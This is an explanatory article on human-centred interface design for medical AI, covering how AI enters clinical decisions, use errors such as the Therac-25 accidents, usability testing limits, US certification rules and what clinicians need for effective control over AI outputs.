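# Human-centred interface design for medical AI and the protection of patients and research participants

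## Medical AI and the people it affects

Medical AI is software that applies patterns learned from data to diagnosis, treatment, monitoring or health advice. People usually see only its output, such as a number in a patient's record, an outline on a scan, a paragraph to sign or a reply in a chat window. Human-centred interface design shapes these interactions around the people who use the software or live with the results. In medicine, this design directly affects safety because it influences whether a doctor notices a wrong output in time and whether the patient has any say.

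An ordinary visit can involve several such systems. A hypothetical 58-year-old woman sees her family doctor about a persistent cough. Her record shows a breast cancer risk score that software computed from her last mammogram. The doctor can see the score and ignore it but cannot change it, and the patient does not know it exists. The doctor orders a chest CT, and a second program outlines a small spot in the left lung on the scan. The radiologist sees the outline and can dismiss it. The family doctor sees only the radiologist's report and may never learn that the program flagged anything.

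Meanwhile, a third program has turned the conversation in the consulting room into a draft note. The doctor can change any of it before signing, if there is time to read it. The patient may find the note online later, but she can only ask for corrections. That evening she pastes the CT report into a chatbot and asks whether she should worry. Only she sees the answer, so no clinician can correct it. The note-writer and the chatbot both run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to read and write language. Even if they were equally accurate, she would be much less protected at home than in the clinic.

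### How AI enters a decision

Sorting these systems by what they contribute to a decision is more useful here than sorting them by technique. The systems that contribute least show information and leave the conclusion to the reader. One example is Mammo Risk, whose US clearance DeepHealth announced in November 2026. According to RTTNews' *RadNet* (2026), it uses a routine 3D mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within three, four or five years. The clinician still decides whether she needs extra imaging.

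Warnings also take up clinicians' attention. The company release *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) describes qCT Lung, which helps physicians detect lung nodules 4 to 30 millimetres across on CT scans. A mark on a scan that someone is already reading is less disruptive than an alarm that interrupts a nurse because a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Some medical software recommends a particular action. In Utah, Doctronic runs an AI that handles prescription renewal requests. It checks the earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and then either recommends renewal or requests more information. Utah officials waived the rules that would have prevented this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). At the stage described in Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia,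 de hol az orvos?* (2026), a doctor still had to approve every recommendation before it reached the pharmacy. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in roughly 6 or 7 of every 100 requests. The figures come from a limited number of cases and from doctors inside the programme, so they provide little evidence about rare dangers.

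A draft written by AI is also a recommendation, presented as finished text that the doctor has to edit in order to disagree. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports that software that drafts radiology reports received a "breakthrough" designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The designation can speed up review but does not permit sale.

Some software acts within limits that a clinician sets in advance. One example is UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the blood glucose targets. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software computes the next insulin instruction from the clinician's settings, without the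 clinician approving each dose.

A single medical task, such as insulin dosing, can fall at several points on this range. Open Minds' *FDA Approves DreaMed Diabetes’ AI Clinical Decision Support For Type 2 Diabetes* (2021) covers DreaMed's Advisor Pro, which recommends dose changes to a primary care clinician, who decides. UpDoc instructs the patient, who still takes the insulin. Insulet's SmartAdjust technology automates much of the dosing, and the FDA cleared it for type 2 diabetes after reviewing a study in which 289 adults used it for 13 weeks. The same arithmetic error could occur in all three, but a different person would be in a position to catch it in each.

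Software acts alone when it takes a step and a human reviews it only afterwards, if at all. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how Nolla Health's acne pilot, also in Utah, is moving towards this in stages. The patient scans her face with a phone and fills in her medical history, and the software scores the acne and picks one of eight topical medicines. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

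Finally, some systems advise patients directly, as general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT do when people ask about symptoms. This category overlaps with the others, since a chatbot may inform, warn or recommend. It is treated separately because no clinician reviews the output before someone acts on it.

These roles are not sharply separated. In August 2026 the FDA invited comment on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a non-binding discussion paper. It proposes grading software both by how independently it acts and by how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even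 though both outputs are only text.

Careful phrasing does not move a product down the scale. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that an output can direct action without using "recommend" or "should" by becoming more specific and personal. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) raises the problem that a conversation can also start with general information and grow more directive turn by turn. A designer therefore has to look at what people do with an output, however the product is labelled.

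*Clinical decision support* is software that gives a clinician information, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. It covers the first three roles in this classification, but not software that itself acts or addresses the patient. An *override* is a person's decision to do something other than what the system recommends. With decision support, a clinician can override before anything happens to the patient, but in Nolla's later stages the reviewing physician can only correct a prescription that has already gone out. Permission to override may also be of little use to a clinician who lacks the time or knowledge to do so.

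### How many systems there are

Nobody has a full count of medical AI systems, but the nearest thing is the FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices, which held 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of these and cardiovascular medicine for 154, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The FDA cleared 1,553 of the devices through its 510(k) route, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale and usually requires no new clinical trial.

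The FDA warns that its device lists are not comprehensive, because it identifies devices mainly from the summaries in their authorisation documents. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) adds that the AI list leaves out health software outside device regulation. This omission matters for the woman with the chatbot because consumer tools are multiplying, according to MedTech Dive.

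Sources also disagree about whether any authorised device uses an LLM. Mesko finds none, while the law firm McGuireWoods describes UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as using LLMs to talk with patients. The FDA's decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model, so anyone counting LLM devices from such summaries would probably miss UpDoc. UpDoc's dosing logic is separate from the conversation, and under the update plan the FDA authorised, it must stay deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same instruction.

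### Two kinds of mistake

Software that flags a condition can miss people who have it and flag people who do not. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. The figures below are invented and describe a sepsis alarm monitoring 1,000 hospital patients.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
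| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient has sepsis | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Patient does not have sepsis | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The software detects 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis (80% sensitivity) and correctly raises no alarm for 855 of the 950 patients without it (90% specificity). Even with these rates, 95 of the 135 alarms that nurses on this ward receive are false, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 19 to 1. Only about 30% of alarms are correct, a figure known as the positive predictive value.

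### Human-centred design

Human-centred design starts from that nurse's shift. The international standard for the field, ISO 9241-210, describes the process as a cycle. Designers first study who will use the system, for which tasks, and in what surroundings. They then set requirements, such as that a nurse can tell within a few seconds which patient an alarm concerns and what has changed. They build a possible solution, perhaps only a sketch at first, and test it with users. If the test goes badly, they return to whichever step was at fault. Often they had misunderstood the work, even though the screen layout was fine.

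A British project went through much of this cycle using prototypes that only appeared to be AI. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes six versions of a decision-support tool that gave clinicians different amounts of information and direction. The team consulted working clinicians to develop a realistic prototype and refined the test cases with a patient and public panel. Practising clinicians then used the prototypes in mock consultations with actors as patients, deciding whether to move someone with diabetes to insulin or whether to advise a caesarean. Each clinician worked through three cases with three of the six versions, and the researchers interviewed them immediately afterwards. Other clinicians reviewed the transcripts.

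In Lawton and colleagues' simulations with NHS staff, clinicians and actors both worried about what happens when the tool and the clinician disagree, and both expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. Simulations cannot show what happens to real patients. But Lawton and colleagues were right to run them before they had a finished recommendation engine, because they could still ask whether the tool should recommend anything, rather than only how best to present its recommendations.

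Making a medical product pleasant is a different and smaller aim than protecting patients. UpDoc's plan for future updates covers colours and icons as well as the maximum insulin dose that a clinician can set. Patients may well like the new colours and still misread the number of units early in the morning. The company had to test whether patients read it correctly, and the FDA's summary describes studies in which clinicians, and patients with varying experience of technology, carried out the critical tasks. Such usability tests have limits.

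A system can be poorly designed even if its model is accurate. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients, one declining and one recovering, whose measurements match at a given moment. A model that uses only the measurements from that moment makes the same prediction for both, though one patient is nearly ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. The paper also describes models whose developers assumed that a laboratory result is available when staff take the sample, although it arrives later with the report. Such a model can score well on stored records but be unusable on a ward.

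Evidence about what happens to patients is scarcer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Thirty-four were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had results on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Accuracy figures are, for the most part, the only evidence on the other devices, but the lack of outcome data does not make those devices harmful or useless. In December 2026 ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in US hospitals.

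### Clinicians, patients and research participants

Interface design can protect or fail three groups of people, who want different things from it. Clinicians need usable information, enough time to judge it, and protection from blame for choices that others made. Lawton and colleagues call a clinician who takes that blame a "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer chip. The clinician absorbs the liability of developers and managers for decisions the clinician could not control.

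Patients bear the physical consequences of an error and may be less able than a professional to tell when an output is unreliable, so the FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry greater risk. Research participants are the people a study examines. They may be patients or clinicians, such as the doctors in the British mock consultations. Some may not notice that they are being studied, for example in a *silent trial*, where researchers run an AI system on live patient data while hiding its output from those giving care.

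These interests conflict in Nolla's acne pilot. Patients gain cheap access to treatment. HealthDay reports that the app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. The software writes each prescription under a clinician's name, so that clinician has reason to want every one checked. The first 500 patients have a further interest because Utah is using their cases to find out if the software prescribes safely, whether or not anyone calls the pilot research.

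The company argues that acne creams carry little risk, mostly redness, dryness or peeling. That is a fair point for these eight medicines, but it would not apply to stronger drugs. If the physician at the last stage samples one prescription in ten at random, any single bad prescription has a nine in ten chance of escaping review. Checking all of them would protect the named clinician and the patient who received the wrong cream, but it would also reduce the saving that drew patients to the app. Utah's medical licensing board, which had protested that nobody consulted it about Doctronic, met Nolla before this pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

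## Use error and how it is designed out

A patient who uses UpDoc, the insulin app, might misread "16 units" as "10" and inject too little. Safety engineers call this a *use error*, meaning an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected. Unlike the older phrase "user error", which blames the person, this term leaves the cause open. The patient may have been careless, or the digits may have been small and grey.

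The neutral term "use error" keeps attention on the design, which the company can change. A company cannot make thousands of patients more alert, but it can enlarge the digits or ask for confirmation when a dose differs sharply from the previous day's. If it blames the patient, the investigation usually stops there and the next patient gets the same screen. People who expect blame also tend not to report near misses. Users can still be at fault, and IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, treats "abnormal use" separately, meaning deliberate misuse that the maker could not reasonably design against.

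The standard also separates use errors from malfunctions, but AI makes the two harder to tell apart. The invented sepsis alarm described earlier misses 10 of 50 patients even when it works as designed. A nurse who assumes a patient is fine because the alarm hasn't sounded has made a use error. The maker knows the miss rate and could have predicted this error.

### The Therac-25

The best-documented case of interaction failure in medicine is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that ran on conventional, hand-written software rather than AI. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

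The machine had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread out a weak beam before it reached the patient. In X-ray mode, a beam with roughly a hundred times the current struck a metal target, which converted it to X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode, and the danger was that the strong beam could fire with no target in its path.

In March 1986 an operator of a radiotherapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She noticed, went back to correct the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields within a few seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could fail to register a correction made during that time. Her screen showed the right prescription, but the machine fired a beam at the X-ray current with the turntable set for electrons.

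The console then displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the operator's manual did not explain. It also incorrectly showed that the patient had received far too little radiation, and it classed the event as a pause, which meant the operator could resume treatment by pressing the "P" key once. Pauses were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator pressed "P", and the patient received a second overdose. She could not hear or see him because the intercom and the video link to the treatment room were not working.

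Three weeks later it happened again, with the same operator and another patient. The hospital's physicist and the operator then repeated the entry until they could produce the message at will, and found that the fault depended on typing speed. AECL's engineers had failed to reproduce it after the first accident because they entered the data more slowly than someone who did it all day. This matters for any test of medical software, because a developer trying out a screen does not behave like a practised user.

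The operator mistyped but corrected the mistake, and she had good reason to continue after the error message because she had long experience of harmless pauses. AECL had also removed a protection that did not depend on her, the separate hardware interlocks, and relied on software instead. The earlier Therac-20 contained the same software fault, but its interlocks shut off the beam, and users noticed little more than blown fuses.

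Operators had complained about typing the same settings twice, so AECL let them copy values by pressing return, which created some of the danger. Leveson and Turner warn that making a machine as easy as possible to use can conflict with safety. After the Tyler accidents, AECL first told hospitals to remove the cursor-up key and tape over its contact, a remedy the FDA judged inadequate.

### Errors that ordering software made easier

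The Therac-25 had a programming fault as well as interface problems, but software can also cause use errors when it works as its designers specified. In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Ross Koppel and colleagues (2005) studied a US teaching hospital where doctors ordered drugs by computer. Hospitals had bought such systems largely to prevent medication errors, particularly those caused by bad handwriting. The researchers interviewed staff, watched them work, ran focus groups and surveyed 261 junior doctors.

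"Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors" (2005) identified 22 ways in which a hospital's electronic ordering system made medication errors more likely. The ordering screen listed the quantities that the pharmacy stocked, and doctors took these as guidance on what to prescribe. If the pharmacy kept 10 mg tablets of a drug that patients usually take at 20 or 30 mg, a doctor new to that drug might order 10. To see all of a patient's drugs, a doctor might have to look through as many as 20 screens. Stopping an old dose and starting a new one were separate steps, so a doctor could easily start the new dose and forget to stop the old one, leaving the patient on both.

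The study covered one hospital and one system, which was already old at the time. It mostly recorded what staff had seen and did not count injuries or compare computer ordering with paper, so it cannot show that computer ordering did more harm than good. It does show that a system can remove one kind of error and add others that nobody was looking for. The dose list is a good example because every number on it was correct.

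### Reports from the operating room

A recent case involving AI is much harder to interpret. The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons track their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about the device's first three years, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after the addition.

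Reports rose from fewer than three a year to roughly 25. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 patients over about four years. In most of these cases, the system had allegedly shown surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. The injuries include a leak of the fluid around the brain, a punctured skull base and two strokes after damage to a major artery.

None of this establishes that AI caused the injuries. The reports are unconfirmed, several may describe the same incident, and the FDA says they cannot be used alone to assign blame. The rise is also hard to interpret without the number of operations in each period, because a device used ten times as often will produce more reports even if it is equally safe. The two patients who had strokes are suing, and both allege that the AI contributed. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them, and Integra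 LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of any causal connection.

Another reason for caution is that the typical complaint is about instrument location, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. Acclarent described the AI as identifying parts of the anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. New software could have disturbed the older tracking function, and one of the suits alleges something close to this, but showing it would require the device's logs and a technical reconstruction like the one at Tyler.

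Reuters also describes at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. It later told Reuters that its device had missed only one event, that no patient was harmed, and that some incidents involved problems with data display. If clinicians looked for an event that the monitor had detected and could not find it, the product failed them even though the algorithm worked, and the display is the place to look for the cause of their confusion.

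### How usability engineering works

IEC 62366-1 and the FDA's guidance on human factors (the study of how people interact with equipment) set out much the same process for finding use errors before a device is sold. The maker first describes the users, their surroundings and everything they have to do with the device. It then identifies the *critical tasks*, those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all, such as reading the dose in an insulin app.

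Designers next run early tests with a handful of patients, while the design is still easy to change. If two of six people read the previous dose as the current one, the designers change the screen and test again. They redesign before adding a warning or more training, because both depend on the same attention and memory that failed.

The last step is a validation test of the finished product. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) calls for at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so an app for patients and clinicians needs at least 30. Participants carry out the critical tasks in realistic conditions, with only the training that real users would get. Observers record errors and close calls, then ask each participant what happened. The test has no pass mark, and even one serious error in 15 attempts requires an explanation and often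 another redesign.

Companies do not always have to send human factors validation data to the FDA. In May 2026 the agency issued final guidance on what to submit, and Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* that it adds a decision point to the 2022 draft. Under the draft, an application for a new device with any critical task had to include validation data. Companies now also consider the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing safeguards. humanfactors.ca's *FDA submission guidance updates* lists reasons to include a test, such as novel technology and recent recalls attributed to use error. Many AI products would count as novel technology. Lenz expects reviewers to keep asking for the data and thinks more devices may end up needing a study.

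### What 15 users can find

Suppose a problem affects a proportion *p* of users. The chance that one randomly chosen participant avoids it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* participants avoid it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing the problem at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A test with 15 people has a 96% chance (1 − 0.8^15) of revealing a problem that affects 20% of users, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that affects 1%.

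| Share of users affected | 10 participants | 15 participants | 100 participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 89% | 96% | over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 79% | over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 54% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 14% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |

A test needs about 300 participants to have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of users. In a product with 50,000 users, that problem would affect 500 people. If all 15 participants in a test complete a task without error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. A test without errors is therefore weak evidence that a task is safe. If even one participant makes a serious error, however, there is good reason to think something needs fixing.

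The figure of 15 test users has a narrow empirical basis. The FDA's guidance cites *Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003), which reports an experiment in which 60 people used a web-based timesheet. Random groups of 15 found an average of 97% of the problems that the full 60 ran into, and every group found at least 90%. Problems too rare to show up among 60 users were not counted, so the result supports using 15 people to find common faults but does not show how many rare ones they would miss.

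The formula assumes that participants resemble real users and that observers notice every error. Real tests do not fully meet these assumptions, because volunteers know that someone is watching and a one-hour session cannot reproduce the habits that led the Tyler operator to press "P".

AI adds a difficulty that the table does not cover, because a dangerous use error may happen only when the model is wrong and the user accepts its output. If a model errs in 2% of cases and 15 clinicians each work through five, the group can expect to see about one or two wrong outputs in total, so most of the clinicians will have no chance to catch a mistake. Test designers should therefore plant wrong outputs that are as plausible as the model's real ones. Even then, the test mainly finds people who misread or misunderstand the screen. It is much less good at predicting what clinicians will do after six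 months in which the software was nearly always right.

### A testing rule for record software

The FDA's process applies to medical devices. Electronic health records, where much decision support appears, mostly come under another US body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but doctors and hospitals that treat Medicare patients lose money if they use uncertified products. In survey figures from 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system (Legal 500, *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026).

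ONC adopted a certification requirement called *safety-enhanced design* in 2012, after the Institute of Medicine called for more attention to human factors in health software. According to the Federal Register (2025), developers at first had to apply user-centred design to eight functions that ONC thought posed the greatest risk to patients, such as drug orders and allergy checks. The list later grew to 12. Developers could choose their own design process, but they had to test each function with at least ten participants and submit the results for publication. When ONC introduced requirements for decision support, its instructions, *Safety-enhanced design*, indicated that new functions, such as a way for clinicians to send feedback, would probably need testing too.

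Many electronic health record vendors complied poorly with the early version of the certification rule. For *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards* (2015), Raj Ratwani and colleagues read the public reports of 41 large vendors, all of whose products were certified. Fourteen vendors had not stated which design process they used, although the rule required it. Twenty-six had tested with fewer than the 15 participants that testing standards recommended, and only nine had used at least 15 participants with clinical backgrounds.

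Even a good test by the vendor would miss some use errors, because hospitals configure the software themselves. In *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records* (2018), Ratwani and colleagues asked emergency physicians at four US sites to do the same tasks on their own systems, which came from two vendors. When the physicians ordered a course of steroids with a gradually falling dose, the error rate ranged from about 17% at one site to 50% at another. A test with ten participants would very probably reveal an error that common, provided it used the hospital's own screens.

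In December 2025 ONC proposed abolishing the safety-enhanced design requirement in a deregulation package called HTI-5. It argued in the Federal Register that recruiting participants and reporting results took developers time and money, that paperwork had delayed certification without improving design, and that hardly anyone used the published reports. It also proposed dropping the AI "model card", a standard set of information about how a predictive tool was designed and tested, which certified software had to make available to its users.

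The HTI-5 proposed rule drew more than 6,400 public comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association supported removing duplicate requirements but asked ONC to keep the decision support rules, including those on model cards. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that other hospital and clinician groups objected that, without standard disclosures, care providers would have to vet AI themselves. If a vendor doesn't disclose what data it used to train a sepsis model, a small clinic has no obvious way to find out.

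ONC published the final rule on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on December 28. It removes 14 of the 60 certification requirements, down from the 34 ONC had proposed removing. The safety-enhanced design requirement remains in name, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that developers will now attest that they meet it, with no final usability test or report. The rule also removes all the model card requirements and a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC dropped the cards partly because developers reported that most clinical users did not engage with them. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed several of the rule's changes while it was still studying the details.

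ONC has a point about the model cards, since a busy doctor is unlikely to read a page on training data before each prescription. But a hospital committee deciding whether to buy the tool might read it once, and low use by clinicians is a poor measure of its value to that committee. ONC's argument about usability reports is weaker. Ratwani and colleagues could show how badly vendors tested only because the reports were public, and nobody will be able to repeat that study from attestations. Their findings support ONC's complaint that the rule worked poorly, but a regulator could just as reasonably have checked the reports before granting certificates.

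ONC's analysis, quoted by Legal 500, assumes that developers will spend the savings on innovation, so hospitals probably won't see lower prices. Hospitals that still want usability tests or model cards will have to ask for them in their contracts. ONC has said it may address AI oversight again in its next rule, HTI-6, which could appear in draft before the end of 2026.

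## What a clinician needs in order to control a decision

A usability test can show that doctors read a screen correctly, but they may still have no real chance to change what happens next. Suppose a hospital's software drafts discharge summaries, and a junior doctor has five minutes at the end of a shift to sign 30 of them. She is responsible for every line but has no time to check them, so in practice the patients would go home with the same summaries if she weren't there.

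She has *formal authority*, the recognised power to approve or reject, but lacks *effective control*, which means having the knowledge, time, skill and authority to change a decision, not just sign it. People often use "human in the loop" to describe both, so the phrase alone should give a patient little reassurance.

### What effective control requires

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, which names four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. The list omits things a working clinician would quickly notice, such as what happens to people who disagree with the system too often. A fuller list has six conditions.

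The clinician needs information about both the patient and the tool. If a kidney-risk score doesn't show which blood test it used, a doctor can't tell that the test is a week old. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) describes how missing information led to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

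A clinician needs enough time to check the AI's work. If checking an AI-written note properly takes three minutes, a doctor who sees 24 patients a day needs 72 minutes for checking. If the software saves that doctor an hour of typing a day, using it still adds 12 minutes of work unless the doctor stops checking.

Skill covers both knowing how AI tends to fail and being able to reach a medical judgement without it. Medical schools can teach how AI fails, but automation may erode clinicians' ability to judge for themselves. Elish discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, and investigators and journalists have suggested that lost skill helps explain why the crew did not perform the standard stall recovery. A radiologist who has only read scans with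 suspicious spots already outlined might similarly struggle when the outlines are wrong.

Rejecting an output is also of little use without a working alternative. A doctor in a small hospital may distrust the software's reading of a head scan, but if no radiologist is on call, she has nothing to replace it with. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of AI for digestive disease, lists the ability to proceed safely when the system is unavailable as one of the conditions for meaningful oversight. A hospital that dismisses its second readers after buying the software no longer meets this condition, even if the interface stays the same.

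Authority means that the clinician's decision replaces the system's output wherever that output affects the patient's care. If a doctor corrects a risk score in her notes but the appointment system keeps using the old one, the patient's wait does not change. Someone also needs authority over the whole tool, so that a nurse who notices it failing across a ward can get it switched off.

The last condition is that clinicians can disagree without penalty. Managers discourage overrides, even without forbidding them, when they require a written justification for each override but not for each acceptance, or when they rank doctors by speed in a monthly chart. These conditions can partly make up for one another. An experienced doctor needs less time, for example, but experience cannot replace a missing blood result.

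### Control without a signature

All six conditions concern one person at the moment of decision. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) take a wider view in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant their account to apply to other systems too. They argue that a person's presence isn't enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, for example, controls very little.

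They propose two necessary conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts they depend on, so that different reasons or facts would produce different behaviour. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on the usual photographs, but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

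The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospital where its developers built it but failed at other hospitals. It had learned features of the original hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor checking its outputs at the original hospital would have seen mostly correct answers and had little reason to suspect a problem.

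The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same gap arises when a software company knows its system's limits but regards its use as the hospital doctor's business, and the doctor accepts responsibility but overestimates the system.

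On this account, a clinician can have more control over a decision by carefully setting a limit in advance than by pressing a confirmation button. With UpDoc, the insulin app, nobody approves each dose, but the software follows settings that the clinician chose. If she understood those settings, the doses respond to her reasons and trace back to her. The same cannot be said of the junior doctor's 30 summaries. A clinician cannot anticipate everything, though. A patient who is vomiting and has stopped eating may need someone who can change the dose that day, and that person needs the six conditions to be met.

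### The argument for clinician review

The usual case for letting imperfect AI into clinics relies on review by a clinician. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI sometimes makes errors.
2. A clinician reviews each output.
3. The reviewing clinician detects the errors.
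4. The clinician acts on what he or she detects.
5. Therefore patients are protected from the AI's errors.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a difficult case in *The BMJ*. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the choice to forgo a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the override will have delayed the patient's cancer treatment, and the doctor may be liable.

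AI makes errors, but so do endocrinologists, and the argument leaves this out. At the bedside, the doctor knows only that the two assessments conflict. If the doctor and the tool were equally accurate overall at telling benign nodules from malignant ones, each would be right in half of their disagreements.

The claim that a clinician reviews each output holds in this case because conditions were good and the doctor had examined the nodule personally. It holds less well when clinicians are busier or see only the output. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in *Who's really in the loop?* (*The Lancet*, 2026) that time pressure, automation bias (the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence) and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval. In the later stages of Nolla's acne pilot, there is no plan to review every prescription.

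Detection is the step where there is the most evidence of failure. The Regulatory Review reports that clinicians often fail to identify flawed or biased models even when they have explanatory tools meant to expose the flaws. In a paper on diagnostic safety, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says that better AI could make this worse, because clinicians may grow less vigilant if a model rarely errs and miss the few errors that remain. Experiments on reliance are needed to measure how often this happens. In the thyroid case, the doctor noticed a conflict, but there would have been no conflict to notice if the tool had wrongly agreed that the nodule was benign.

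The doctor then has to act, and the incentives favour following the tool. Ordering the recommended biopsy postpones the question of whether the tool is right, while declining it creates paperwork now and a legal risk later. A doctor who is fairly sure the tool is wrong may therefore still order the biopsy. A designer can reduce the paperwork, for instance by letting the doctor record "simple cyst on my examination" in one step, but can't remove the legal risk.

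Small weaknesses at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. If clinicians properly review 80% of the outputs, recognise 60% of the errors they review, and act on 90% of those they recognise, they stop only 43% of the errors (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9), or about 22 of the 50. If they also wrongly reject 2% of the 950 correct outputs, they add 19 errors, and patients receive 47 wrong decisions instead of 50. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error causes, since preventing 22 missed cancers would justify 19 unnecessary biopsies.

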